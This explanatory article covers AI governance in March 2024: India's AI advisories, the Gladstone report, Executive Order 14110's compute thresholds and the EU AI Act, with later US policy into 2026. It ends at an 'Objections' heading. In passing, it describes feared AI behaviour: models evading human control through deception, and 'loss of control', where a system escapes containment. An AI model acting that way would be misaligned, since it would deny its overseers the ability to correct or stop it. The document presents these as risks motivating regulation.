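# AI governance in March 2024: India's advisory, the Gladstone report, the EU AI Act vote, the first UN resolution and US federal agency rules

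## Rules for AI before March 2024

AI governance means deciding who may build and use artificial intelligence, on what terms, and who is responsible when it causes harm. Five documents on the subject came out in March 2024. India's IT ministry sent technology companies an advisory on 1 March and replaced it on 15 March. Gladstone AI, a small American consultancy, published a report that the US State Department had paid for. The European Parliament voted for the EU's AI Act on 13 March, and the UN General Assembly adopted its first resolution on AI on 21 March. On 28 March, the White House budget office told federal agencies how they could use AI.

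On 29 February 2024, almost no binding law dealt specifically with general-purpose AI models, which can write, translate, program and answer questions, and which other companies can build into their own products. The main exception was China, whose rules for public generative AI services had applied since August 2023. EU negotiators had agreed on the AI Act in December 2023, but the EU had not yet passed it. Government Executive's *Agencies are on track with AI executive order deadlines, White House says* (2024) described the US administration as drawing companies into its regulatory efforts "absent binding law". AI had become a subject for presidents and prime ministers because of two OpenAI systems built on general-purpose models, the chatbot ChatGPT, released in November 2022, and the stronger GPT-4, released in March 2023. Officials also worried about faked recordings of candidates, as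 India, the European Union and the United States all had elections coming in 2024.

Laws on fraud, discrimination and consumer protection already applied to anyone using AI. Beyond those, governments had mainly an international declaration and an American executive order to build on.

### The Bletchley Declaration

On 1 November 2023, 28 countries and the EU agreed a joint text on AI safety at Bletchley Park in England. The UK government (2023), as host, presented it as the first agreement of its kind. The 28 countries included China, the United States and India.

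The UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) is about "frontier" AI, meaning highly capable general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced ones of the day. The countries that agreed to it, including the United States and China, worried about deliberate misuse and about "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", in which a system does something its developers did not mean and cannot reliably correct. They singled out cybersecurity and biotechnology, and warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm".

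The Bletchley Declaration imposed no duties. The governments resolved to cooperate, encouraged companies to be open about their safety plans, and accepted that national approaches might differ. They agreed to study the risks together and to develop their own policies and testing tools. They created no body to monitor compliance and set no deadlines, though they promised to meet again in 2024.

The next day, a smaller group went a little further and recognised the importance of working together on safety testing. According to the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), the group included ten countries, the EU and ten companies, among them OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, but not China or India. Britain also set up an AI Safety Institute to test models, and ministers told the UK Parliament that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio would lead an international report on the state of the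 science.

### Executive Order 14110

Two days before the summit opened, President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110. An executive order is an instruction from the president to the executive branch. It cannot make new law, but it can use powers that Congress has already granted. Biden used the Defense Production Act, a Korean War statute that lets a president direct industry for national defence. *Executive Order 14110* (2023), published in the Federal Register, directed the Secretary of Commerce to require reports under that Act from any company developing, or showing an intent to develop, a potential "dual-use foundation model".

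To meet the definition, a model had to be trained on broad data, contain at least tens of billions of parameters and work in many contexts. It also had to perform well at tasks that posed a serious security risk, or be easy to modify so that it did. Such tasks included helping non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, automating cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception. A model still met the definition if its developer added safeguards for users.

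Companies had to report their current and planned training runs and how they protected them. They also had to share the results of red-team tests, in which testers attack a model to find its flaws, and report who held the model's weights and how the weights were protected. Weights are the numbers that a model learns in training and that determine its output. Anyone who copies them can run the model and retrain it to remove the developer's safeguards.

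Because dangerous abilities are hard to establish before a model is built, the order also set a threshold for training compute. Until the Commerce Department wrote better criteria, the reporting duty covered any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if the training data were mainly biological sequences. Owners of very large computing clusters also had to report. The threshold for clusters was a theoretical capacity of 10^20 operations per second in a single data centre with fast internal connections. A cluster running at that speed would reach 10^26 operations in less than twelve days.

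The order required companies to file reports but not to obtain a licence, and it did not stop a company that filed its reports from training or releasing any model.

Biden relied on a different statute for cloud computing, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, and on a national emergency over foreign cyberattacks that Barack Obama had declared in 2015. The Commerce Department was to propose regulations requiring American cloud providers to report foreign customers who trained large models. That rule was still a draft at the end of January 2024, when, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Key AI Actions Following President Biden’s Landmark Executive Order* (2024), the department was already compelling developers to submit reports.

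Most of the order's 36 pages concern the government itself. Biden gave the National Institute of Standards and Technology 270 days to write guidelines for red-team testing. Agencies that oversee critical infrastructure had to assess the risks AI posed to it, and the Secretary of State was to lead work on an international framework. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that supervises agencies' spending and management, had 150 days, until 28 March 2024, to issue guidance on agencies' own use of AI.

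### Counting training compute

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, usually counted in floating-point operations, or FLOP. A chip's performance is a rate, measured in operations per second. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) give the example of an Nvidia A100, a common AI chip of the period, which performs about 1.9 x 10^20 operations in a week at its rated speed.

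For language models there is a shortcut, which Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, set out. A model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For every token, each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition, which makes two operations. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards costs about twice as much, so another four. Hence:

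training compute ≈ 6 x parameters x training tokens

GPT-3, the OpenAI model from which ChatGPT descends, has 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. At about six operations per parameter per token, that training would take about 3 x 10^23 operations. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced the model, gives 3.14 x 10^23. Roughly 1,650 A100 chips could do that in a week at full rated speed, which real chips do not sustain. Biden's general threshold was about 320 times higher. A run of GPT-3's size on biological data would have used about three times the threshold for such data.

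The shortcut leaves out the attention operation, in which a model relates tokens to one another, because it typically took less than a tenth of the total computation in models of GPT-3's generation. The shortcut also needs adjusting for some newer models that use only some of their parameters for each token. *UberWeb* (2026), for example, counts only the 13 billion active parameters of Trinity Large, which has 400 billion in all. Reinforcement learning, in which a model generates answers and learns from their scores, needs a separate calculation, as in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026), because generating the answers also takes computation.

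Which computation to count is therefore a legal question as well as a technical one. Heim and Koessler wanted regulators to count only the main training run, arguing that later fine-tuning usually added about 1% to it. The AI Act instead included all the computation developers use to improve a model before release.

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) noted that in February 2024 no publicly known model had reached Biden's threshold of 10^26 operations, though one appeared to be over the biological threshold. Most developers did not disclose how much compute they used for training. *Data-Centric AI Governance* (2024) lists outside estimates of 2.2 x 10^25 for GPT-4 and 3.9 x 10^24 for Anthropic's Claude 2. If the GPT-4 estimate is right, Biden's threshold was about four and a half times that model's training compute. Training compute was growing about fourfold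 a year, so the threshold was suited to the next generation of models. By the same estimate, the EU's threshold of 10^25 would cover GPT-4.

*Data-Centric AI Governance* calls the American threshold arbitrary and argues that more efficient training will make any such limit futile. Heim and Koessler accept that compute is a crude measure of risk but defend its use because developers can estimate it before training, cloud providers can help confirm it, and small firms fall well below the threshold. They would use it as a first filter and base the required precautions on tests of the model itself. The American threshold seems defensible as a first filter, since it triggered only reporting, but the checking of those reports was weaker. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) credits the order with showing that governments can run a reporting scheme based on compute, but finds that no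 regulator had an independent technical way to verify the figures or detect undeclared runs.

### The end of the order

In October 2024 the White House counted more than a hundred completed actions under the order. Developers had reported test results, training plans and computing clusters to the Commerce Department. A rule to make those reports quarterly was still a proposal.

Donald Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. It is one of 78 entries in the White House's *Executive Order 14148* (2025), whose opening statement of purpose covers diversity programmes, the border and climate policy but does not mention AI. Trump gave his reasons three days later in an order titled "Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence" (Federal Register, 2025). He told his advisers to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order and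 gave OMB 60 days to revise its March 2024 memorandum. Trump's letter to Congress, in the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025), names 14148 as the order that revoked Biden's, though some later accounts, including *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, attribute the revocation to the 23 January order.

Even then, no publicly known finished model had passed 10^26 operations, according to *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025). Companies had reported plans for such models.

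The Trump administration returned to advance notice in 2026. An order of 2 June asks companies to give the government up to 30 days to assess frontier models before release, according to *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance* (Cameron, 2026). *White House Issues Executive Order Targeting Frontier AI Models* (Greenberg Traurig, 2026) describes the resulting framework as voluntary. The administration announced a "super intelligence" order and an accord with industry in September. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) quotes no new enthusiasm for regulation and reports that the vice president praised working with AI companies. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) nevertheless calls the June framework a de facto licensing system. Conner noted in October that the administration had not published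 the framework, so it was unclear which models it covers. Biden's threshold, though crude, was public, and anyone could calculate whether a model met it.

### Five kinds of document

The documents of March 2024 took five different legal forms.

| Document | Whom it binds | What follows from a breach |
|---|---|---|
| Indian ministry's advisory | Nobody by its own force. It tells companies how the ministry reads existing law. | No penalty for ignoring the advisory itself. The ministry can argue that the company has broken the underlying rules. |
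| Consultants' report | Nobody, including the department that paid for it. | Nothing. Congress or an agency would have to act on it. |
| EU regulation | Companies and public bodies in every member state, and foreign firms whose products reach the EU market. | Fines, and orders to change a product or take it off the market. |
| UN General Assembly resolution | No state. It is a recommendation to governments. | Nothing in law. Other governments can quote it at a state that ignores it. |
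| White House memorandum | Federal agencies. | Pressure from inside the government, chiefly from OMB. |

An advisory can have more practical force than its legal status implies. Indian law gives intermediaries, the services that carry or host other people's content, a safe harbour, meaning they are not liable for what users post as long as they meet certain duties. A company that rejects the ministry's reading of those duties risks losing its safe harbour if a court agrees with the ministry. The ministry had already used an advisory to address deepfakes.

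The White House memorandum is mandatory only for federal agencies. Biden's order ends with a standard clause saying that it creates no right anyone can enforce against the government in court, and a citizen who thinks an agency has ignored the memorandum faces the same obstacle. Such documents affect companies mostly as suppliers, when an agency writes the requirements into a contract.

A General Assembly resolution and a consultants' report both depend on other people to act on them. Diplomats may copy a resolution's wording into later agreements, and a legislator may turn a report's recommendation into a bill, but neither is obliged to.

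Only the EU AI Act puts general duties on private companies and sets its own fines for breaking them. As a regulation, it applies without national parliaments having to pass it. It is also much harder to undo than Executive Order 14110, which a later president revoked by including it in a list of rescinded orders. Amending the Act requires the agreement of the European Parliament and the member states' governments.

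## India's permission requirement and the Gladstone report (1 to 15 March)

India's first advisory lasted two weeks. During that time, on 11 March, Gladstone AI published a plan under which American companies would need a government licence to train the most capable models. Both documents were based on the idea that some developers should get permission before releasing a system, or even before building it.

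### Safe harbour and Google's chatbot

Section 79 of India's Information Technology Act, 2000 (the IT Act) gives intermediaries a safe harbour. To keep it, they must follow the government's IT Rules of 2021. Rule 3(1)(b) requires platforms to make reasonable efforts to stop users from posting eleven kinds of content, including obscenity, impersonation, misinformation and threats to public order. A platform that fails in its duties loses the protection and can face prosecution, according to the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology's *Regulating AI and Deepfakes* (2024), an answer to a parliamentary question.

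The ministry had already applied these rules to deepfakes in an advisory of 26 December 2023. It told platforms to remind users at every login what content was prohibited, to remove misinformation and impersonation, and to give victims a simple way to complain. It warned that non-compliant platforms would automatically lose their safe harbour.

All of this concerned what users post. In February 2024, weeks before a general election, a journalist asked Google's Gemini chatbot whether Prime Minister Narendra Modi was a fascist, and Gemini replied that some experts had described his policies that way. Rajeev Chandrasekhar, the minister of state for IT, called the answer a direct violation of the intermediary rules and of criminal law (Sinha 2024, *The Many Questions About India's New AI Advisory*).

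It was unclear whether the intermediary rules applied, because Section 79 deals with third-party content and Google's own system had written the answer. The Internet Governance Project, an academic research group, pointed out that the 2021 rules do not explicitly count AI models as intermediaries. If a chatbot is not an intermediary, its operator has no safe harbour to lose, but also no special protection when the chatbot produces something illegal.

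### The advisory of 1 March

The Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology addressed its new two-page advisory, *Due diligence by Intermediaries / Platforms under the Information Technology Act, 2000* (2024), to "all intermediaries / platforms". Its most contentious clause allowed companies to offer "under-testing / unreliable" AI models, software and algorithms to users on the "Indian Internet" only with the government's explicit permission and a label warning that the output might be wrong. The ministry suggested a "consent popup" for the warning.

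Platforms also had to ensure that their systems did not permit bias or discrimination or threaten the integrity of elections. If a platform's tools could make text, sound or video that might serve as misinformation or a deepfake, the platform was to attach a label or permanent metadata so that the material could be traced to the tool, its user or the first originator. The ministry wanted compliance "with immediate effect" and a status report within 15 days.

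The ministry did not say which office would grant permission, what criteria it would use or when it would decide. It also did not define "unreliable". The clause could cover every large language model, since all of them sometimes give false answers. It also mentioned software and algorithms, so it could cover ordinary programs still in testing. Start-ups objected that only giant corporations could afford the testing and the approval process. Others spoke of a new "license raj", after the system of industrial permits that India largely dismantled in 1991.

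On 4 March Chandrasekhar posted two clarifications on X. In the first he said the advisory applied to "significant platforms" and not to start-ups. In the second he described permission as a kind of insurance that could protect a company from liability if it asked the government before putting an undertested system on the public internet.

Sinha found problems with both. Indian law defines a "significant social media intermediary" but not a "platform", so it was unclear who was exempt. An advisory can only explain existing law, and the ministry cited no provision that allowed it to demand prior approval or to shield a company that had obtained it. If permission was a benefit, it was also odd to deny it to start-ups. The lack of a legal basis was a more serious problem than the vague wording, because clearer definitions would not have given the ministry the power to require approval.

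Exempting companies by size also left a gap. Krutrim, an Indian chatbot launched shortly before the advisory, gave users answers full of errors and invented facts, but the Internet Governance Project observed that it got much less attention than Gemini.

### The replacement of 15 March

The ministry issued its second advisory a day before the status reports were due. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, compared it with the first, as did two commentaries for companies, Lexplosion's *MEITY publishes revised Advisory on deployment of AI models by intermediaries* and JSA's *Revised MeitY Advisory on deployment of AI models* (2024).

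| Subject | 1 March | 15 March |
|---|---|---|
| Under-tested or unreliable models | Explicit government permission and a warning label | Warning label only |
| Consent pop-up | Suggested | Suggested, "or equivalent mechanism" |
| Unlawful content | Platforms must not let users share it through AI | Kept; JSA and IAPP read it as extending to other laws |
| Bias, discrimination and elections | Systems must not permit bias or discrimination or threaten elections | Kept |
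| Notice to users | Terms of service must explain the penalties for unlawful content | Kept |
| Synthetic content | Label or permanent metadata | Kept; JSA adds that it must also identify whoever altered the content |
| Status report | Within 15 days | Dropped |
| Penalties | Possible prosecution under the IT Act and criminal law | Kept |

The ministry replaced its first set of instructions with a second that kept most of the originals, though some accounts, including Nachiappan's *India's Nimble AI Approach* (2024), describe this as a withdrawal. The second text again applied to all intermediaries and platforms. Start-ups no longer needed the minister's exemption from seeking permission, but they had to label unreliable models. The ministry still had not defined "unreliable" or explained what label would be acceptable, and JSA continued to doubt that the advisory was enforceable.

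Nachiappan saw the reversal as evidence that the government was nimble and preferred to act on problems as they arose. The ministry corrected its mistake quickly, but it would probably have heard the same objections if it had consulted companies before 1 March.

### From advisory to binding rules

India later gave the labelling requirement, but not the permission requirement, a proper legal basis. In November 2025 the ministry published the India AI Governance Guidelines, a voluntary framework drafted by a committee. The guidelines advise relying on existing laws for now instead of passing a separate AI act. They also recommend clarifying how the IT Act's definition of an intermediary applies to systems that generate content themselves, the difficulty that Gemini's answer had exposed.

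On 10 February 2026 the ministry amended the IT Rules to cover "synthetically generated information", effective 20 February. Unlike the 2024 advisories, the amended rules have statutory force. They define the term as audio, images or video that a computer has created or altered so that it seems real, excluding routine editing. The definition does not cover text, which the advisories had included.

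Companies that offer tools for making such material must label it prominently and, where technically feasible, embed permanent metadata with a unique identifier. Large social media platforms must ask users whether an upload is synthetic and use technical measures to check the answer. The ministry also cut the deadline for obeying court or government takedown orders from 36 hours to three. A platform that ignores these duties risks losing its safe harbour, so the 2026 rules affect companies more than the first advisory did, even though nobody needs permission to launch a model.

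### The Gladstone report

The American proposal for licensing came from a study commissioned by the State Department's Bureau of International Security and Nonproliferation, which works on weapons control. The bureau invited bids in October 2022, a month before ChatGPT appeared, for a study that would help it decide whether to add AI to the risks it monitors. Gladstone AI, a four-person company that briefed officials on AI, won the $250,000 contract, according to TIME's *U.S. Must Move ‘Decisively’ to Avert ‘Extinction-Level’ Threat From AI*. It delivered a 247-page report on 26 February 2024 and published it on 11 March.

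*Defense in Depth* (Harris, Harris and Beall, 2024) states on its first page that its views "do not reflect the views of the United States Department of State". The department did not answer TIME's questions, but an official confirmed to CNN that it had commissioned the work, Egan reported. Many headlines therefore correctly called the report "government-commissioned", but its recommendations were not government policy.

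The plan deals with two dangers. The first is weaponization, in which people use AI, possibly a model stolen from an American lab, to design or carry out catastrophic biological, chemical or cyber attacks. The second is loss of control, in which a system becomes so capable that it escapes all human efforts to contain it. Harris and colleagues argued that competition makes both worse, because companies expect the first to build human-level AI to take most of the profit and so have little commercial reason to slow down for safety.

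The Gladstone report draws on conversations with more than 200 people in government, AI companies, cloud providers and research groups. Jeremie Harris, Gladstone's chief executive, said in GZERO Media's *Avoiding extinction* that these people included sceptics, and that government weapons experts had tried to find flaws in the recommendations. Even so, much of the evidence from inside the labs consists of selected anonymous remarks, which show that some employees thought their company's precautions were inadequate, but not how many of those interviewed agreed.

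Some AI lab employees privately put the chance of an AI incident with global and irreversible effects during 2024 at between 4% and 20%. No such incident occurred, but this is only weak evidence against the estimates, because even at 20% the most likely outcome was that none would. The data scientist David Bader said in TheStreet's *Expert on government-commissioned AI threat report* (2024) that there was "a lot of hype" around the subject but also real threats.

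### Five lines of effort

Harris and colleagues divided their plan into five "lines of effort":

1. Within one to three years, the president would set interim safeguards for developers, tighten controls on the AI supply chain, and create an observatory to follow the most advanced systems.
2. Agencies would train staff, agree on warning signs and write contingency plans for AI emergencies.
3. The government would pay for safety research, including work on alignment (making systems pursue the goals their developers intend), and develop technical standards.
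4. Congress would create a licensing agency, the Frontier AI Systems Administration, and a system of civil and criminal liability.
5. The United States would seek a treaty, an international agency to verify compliance, and joint supply controls with its allies.

The fourth was the most radical. Developers would need the agency's permission to train and release models above a certain level of training compute, and training above a higher level would be illegal. Developers would have a legal duty of care, including keeping their models' weights secure. The agency would have emergency powers to suspend licences and, at the extreme, to halt development generally. Companies could sue for their losses if an emergency order proved unjustified.

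The Gladstone report also recommended that the authorities consider outlawing publishing the weights of powerful models, possibly with prison sentences. Edouard Harris, Gladstone's chief technology officer, told TIME that open source was "overall massively positive for the world". But he and his co-authors worried that users could cheaply strip a model's safeguards once they had its weights, and he stressed that developers could not undo a release. Greg Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, replied that an American ban might simply send open-source developers to Europe.

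Gladstone proposed using an "AI breakout timeline" to decide how strict the limits should be. This is the time an actor would need to train a model from scratch that equals the best existing one. The term resembles "breakout time" in nuclear policy, the time a country needs to produce enough material for a bomb. In Gladstone's example, regulators aim for a timeline of at least 18 months for a model equal to GPT-4, under worst-case assumptions.

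OpenAI has never disclosed GPT-4's training compute, but an outside estimate based on work by the research group Epoch AI puts it at 2.1 x 10^25 operations. At its rated speed, an Nvidia A100 chip performs about 1.5 x 10^22 operations in 18 months, so roughly 1,400 of these chips could supply that much compute in the same period. Real chips run more slowly than their rating, which raises the number needed, while better algorithms reduce it. A regulator with this target would have to track clusters much smaller than those of the big labs and tighten its limits as algorithms improved.

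### The example tiers

Gladstone illustrated the principle with four tiers, divided at 10^23, 10^24 and 10^25 operations. In this example, models in the fourth tier carried too great a risk of loss of control for anyone to build yet. A model could also enter the third tier by scoring 70% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. The placements below use outside estimates for Claude 2 and GPT-4 and OpenAI's own figure for GPT-3.

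| Model | Training compute (operations) | Tier by compute |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (2020) | 3.1 x 10^23 | Second |
| Claude 2 (2023) | 3.9 x 10^24 | Third |
| GPT-4 (2023) | 2.1 x 10^25 | Fourth, prohibited |

GPT-4's training compute is twice the Gladstone report's prohibition threshold of 10^25 FLOP, but well below the reporting threshold in Executive Order 14110. The EU also chose 10^25 FLOP as a threshold, but for extra duties rather than a ban.

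TIME instead describes the example limit as "just above" the compute used to train GPT-4 and Google's Gemini. A limit of 10^25 fits that description only if GPT-4 took less than half the computation that outsiders estimate. The executive summary gives the 18-month target but no compute figures, so it can't confirm either description.

Even readers who shared Gladstone's fears thought these thresholds far too low. Taken literally, they would have banned training models that millions of people were already using, and some of these readers wanted any outright ban to start no lower than 10^27. Gladstone replied that all the numbers were illustrations of how to calculate consistent thresholds, and that a regulator should set its own because any fixed figure would soon be out of date. The executive summary supports this, since it leaves regulators to choose and update the limits. The example still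 shows how severe the result can be when a regulator combines an 18-month margin with worst-case assumptions.

Allen objected on political grounds, telling TIME that the government was "extremely unlikely" to outlaw training above a threshold, "absent some kind of exogenous shock".

### Licensing in US policy since 2024

Allen was right for two years. Washington moved away from regulation, and Donald Trump revoked Biden's reporting requirement in January 2025. Something like the shock came in April 2026, when Anthropic warned that its Mythos model was so good at finding software flaws that criminals could use it to attack critical networks.

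Trump's Executive Order 14409 of 2 June introduced the voluntary reviews of up to 30 days. Under the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models", using classified tests of their ability to carry out cyberattacks. Participating developers give the government access before other trusted partners, whom they can choose with officials. The order relies on capability tests, whereas Gladstone's example used training compute. Under Section 3(c), this part of the order cannot be read as authorising a mandatory licence.

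Officials intervened more in practice. Later in June, the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using two new Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic took both offline. Two weeks later, the government allowed a limited release of Mythos 5, and OpenAI restricted its GPT-5.6 Sol to customers the administration had approved, as O'Brien (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*. OpenAI said it did not want such a process to become the long-term default. By July, the administration was deciding who got early access to the newest models, according to CNBC's *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), though a White House official denied that it gave approvals.

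In September six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", which provides for internal controls and independent audits. Duball describes it as self-regulation in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. On 3 December the companies and the administration agreed that the labs would hire outside safety auditors by the end of the month, according to Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). They also set January dates for control standards and board reviews, according to Stan's *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (2026). The accord is nonbinding, but AiSeek's news summary *Trump Administration Imposes New AI Safety Rules* (2026) reports that in October the administration required AI companies to report security incidents,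 without specifying penalties.

Congress has moved closer to Gladstone's fourth line of effort. In June 2026, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan circulated a House draft that would have overridden state AI laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). The FRONTIER Act followed in July, with audits, incident reports and risk assessments for the largest developers (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). Senate negotiators went further in September with a draft that included a duty of care and a power to block unsafe models (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026).

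By early December three stronger House and Senate proposals were on the table, none of them yet law. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compare them:

- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require government approval before the release of an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect formalise what the administration already does.
- Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would set up independent evaluations and let the government block dangerous models, but it contains no binding federal safety standards.
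- The SAFE AI Act, a bipartisan discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. It would also let officials limit how fast a developer's models gain capabilities, or what resources go into building them.

The SAFE AI Act is closest to Gladstone's proposed training limits, because its restrictions on resources could cover compute. Most of its provisions would take effect only after 18 months, although the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately. The United States has not adopted the fixed ceiling on training compute, the criminal penalties for publishing weights or the international agency that Gladstone proposed. The controls it has adopted came after Anthropic warned about a particular model, and they focus on cyberattacks, only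 one of the dangers Gladstone described.

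## The European Parliament adopts the AI Act (13 March)

The European Parliament approved the AI Act by 523 votes to 46, with 49 abstentions, two days after Gladstone AI published its licensing plan. The Act lets companies train models without a licence. It bans a few uses of AI, puts duties on companies that sell or use AI for sensitive purposes, and sets separate rules for the makers of general-purpose models.

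### From proposal to law

The European Commission, which drafts EU legislation, proposed the Act in April 2021. It based the Act on EU product safety law, under which a manufacturer states what a product is for and meets stricter requirements if that use is dangerous. This approach did not suit general-purpose models, because their developers do not choose a particular use. The Commission's draft had no separate rules for these models.

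The Council of the EU and the European Parliament, which amend and pass EU laws, both added rules for general-purpose AI to the draft Act. The Council, which represents national governments, did so in the position it agreed on 6 December 2022, six days after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Parliament's position, adopted on 14 June 2023, included specific duties for the companies that made the underlying models. That November, France, Germany and Italy pressed for those companies to regulate themselves through codes of conduct instead. France's Mistral and Germany's Aleph Alpha were start-ups that hoped to compete with the American labs.

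The last round of talks took 37 hours, according to Agence Europe's *European Parliament welcomes progress represented by agreement on legislation on artificial intelligence* (2024), and ended in a deal on 9 December 2023. Under the deal, every maker of a general-purpose model would have some basic duties, and makers of the most capable models would also have to manage the risks.

About 85% of the members who took part in the March vote backed that deal. Brando Benifei, one of the two members who led Parliament's work on the bill, called it "the world's first binding law on artificial intelligence" in Parliament's press release on the vote, *Artificial Intelligence Act*. China's rules on generative AI came first, though the EU's law covers far more. Some of the sharpest criticism within Parliament concerned surveillance. Patrick Breyer, a German member from the Pirate Party, argued that the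 exceptions for police would help governments introduce facial recognition in public places.

Lawyers and linguists then had to check the text. The Council approved it on 21 May, and the two institutions signed it on 13 June, according to European Sources Online, a database of EU documents. The Act appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 12 July and entered into force on 1 August 2024, the date from which its later deadlines are counted.

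### How the Act sorts AI systems

The Act bans social scoring, predicting crime solely by profiling a person, and AI that manipulates people or exploits their vulnerabilities. It also bans emotion recognition at work and in schools, and scraping images of faces from the internet or CCTV to build facial recognition databases. Companies may not use biometric data to infer someone's race, religion or sexual orientation. Police may use real-time facial recognition in public only in a few listed situations.

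A system counts as high-risk if it is a safety part of a product that needs an independent safety check under EU law, such as a medical device, or if its maker intends it for a sensitive use listed in an annex to the Act. The annex covers areas such as hiring, education, credit, critical infrastructure, border control and the courts. Tools in these areas are exempt from the high-risk category if they do only a narrow procedural task or otherwise have no real influence on a decision.

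Most duties for high-risk systems fall on the provider, the company that develops a system and sells it or puts it into use under its own name. Providers must assess and reduce risks, make the system accurate, and design it so that people can oversee it. The final text, published by the Council of the EU, also requires them to keep technical documents for ten years and logs for at least six months. A provider that has reason to think its system breaks the rules must immediately fix, withdraw, disable or recall it.

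The Act requires deployers, the organisations that use a system, to follow the provider's instructions, assign oversight to trained staff with the authority to act, and suspend the system if it appears dangerous. A company that buys a system and puts its own brand on it, or substantially modifies it, takes on the provider's duties.

Outside these categories, the Act mainly requires disclosure. Chatbot providers must make sure users know they are dealing with a machine, and anyone who publishes a deepfake must label it. Most systems, such as spam filters, face no significant new requirements.

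DW's *European Parliament gives final approval to landmark AI law* (2024) reported fines ranging from €7.5 million to €35 million, but large companies can face higher fines because the limits also depend on turnover. The maximum for a banned practice is €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For most other breaches it is €15 million or 3%, and for giving the authorities false information it is €7.5 million or 1%. A company with a turnover of €10 billion could therefore pay up to €700 million for a banned practice. For small firms, the limit is the lower of the two amounts.

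### The rules for general-purpose models

The European Commission usually treats a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate language, or make images or video from text. GPT-3 would narrowly qualify. The Commission's *General FAQ*, which explains its guidelines on these models, calls the threshold indicative because some models above it are too specialised to count and some below it are versatile enough.

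Makers of these models must write technical documentation for the authorities and give companies that build on the models enough information to understand their abilities and limits. They must also have a policy for complying with EU copyright law and publish a summary of the training data. Makers based outside the EU must appoint a representative in the EU.

The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk, meaning a risk of large-scale harm, if its training took more than 10^25 operations. That is a tenth of the threshold in Biden's executive order. The maker must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model reaching the threshold or of learning that the model will reach it. The maker can argue that the model is less capable than the most advanced ones, but its duties continue unless the Commission agrees. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities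 or impact are equivalent.

A maker of a model with systemic risk has four further duties:

- to evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial (red-team) testing;
- to assess and reduce systemic risks at EU level;
- to track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models;
- to protect the model and the computers it runs on against theft and attack.

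The maker must notify the Commission but does not need its approval before releasing the model. Companies can show that they comply by following a code of practice, or propose their own methods and let the Commission judge whether these are adequate.

### Ranking job applicants

Suppose a developer trains a model with 200 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens. At six operations per parameter per token, the training takes 1.8 x 10^25 operations, so the Act presumes that the model poses systemic risk. A company then fine-tunes the model on 100 million tokens of old job applications and hiring decisions, and uses the tuned model to rank its applicants.

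The developer must meet all the duties above: the documentation, the copyright policy, the training summary, and the four duties for systemic risk. It must also agree in writing with the company on what information and technical access it will provide so that the company can meet its own obligations. Suppliers of free and open-source tools other than general-purpose models are exempt from making such an agreement.

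Fine-tuning does not make the company responsible for the model as a whole. Under the Commission's guidelines, that happens only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. Here that threshold would be 6 x 10^24 operations, and the company used about 1.2 x 10^20, or one fifty-thousandth of it.

However, the company is the provider of a high-risk system. The European Commission's *Employment*, a page of worked examples, classifies applicant-ranking tools as high-risk even when recruiters can override them, because the scores are a primary input to the decision and could lower the ranking of women or disabled candidates. McCann FitzGerald's *Employment Spotlight*, an Irish law firm's commentary on the Commission's draft guidelines, warns employers not to assume that adding a "human in the loop" will change the classification. A tool that only sorts CVs into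 a searchable database would be exempt.

As provider, the company must check its data for bias. A model trained on past hiring decisions can repeat past discrimination. The company must also document the system, build in logging and human oversight, and assess whether the system meets the Act's requirements. For hiring tools, it can do this assessment without an outside examiner. It then registers the system in an EU database.

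Because the company also uses the tool, it has a deployer's duties. It must make sure the data it enters are relevant, monitor the results, keep the logs, and tell staff representatives and applicants that it uses AI. A rejected applicant can ask what part the system played in the decision. If the company sold the tool to other employers, they would have these duties instead. If the company added a feature that inferred candidates' emotions from video interviews, it would break a ban that the Commission reads as covering recruitment.

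The developer's safety tests may not cover hiring. Checking whether the ranking is fair is mainly up to the company, which may know much less about the model than the developer does.

### Objections

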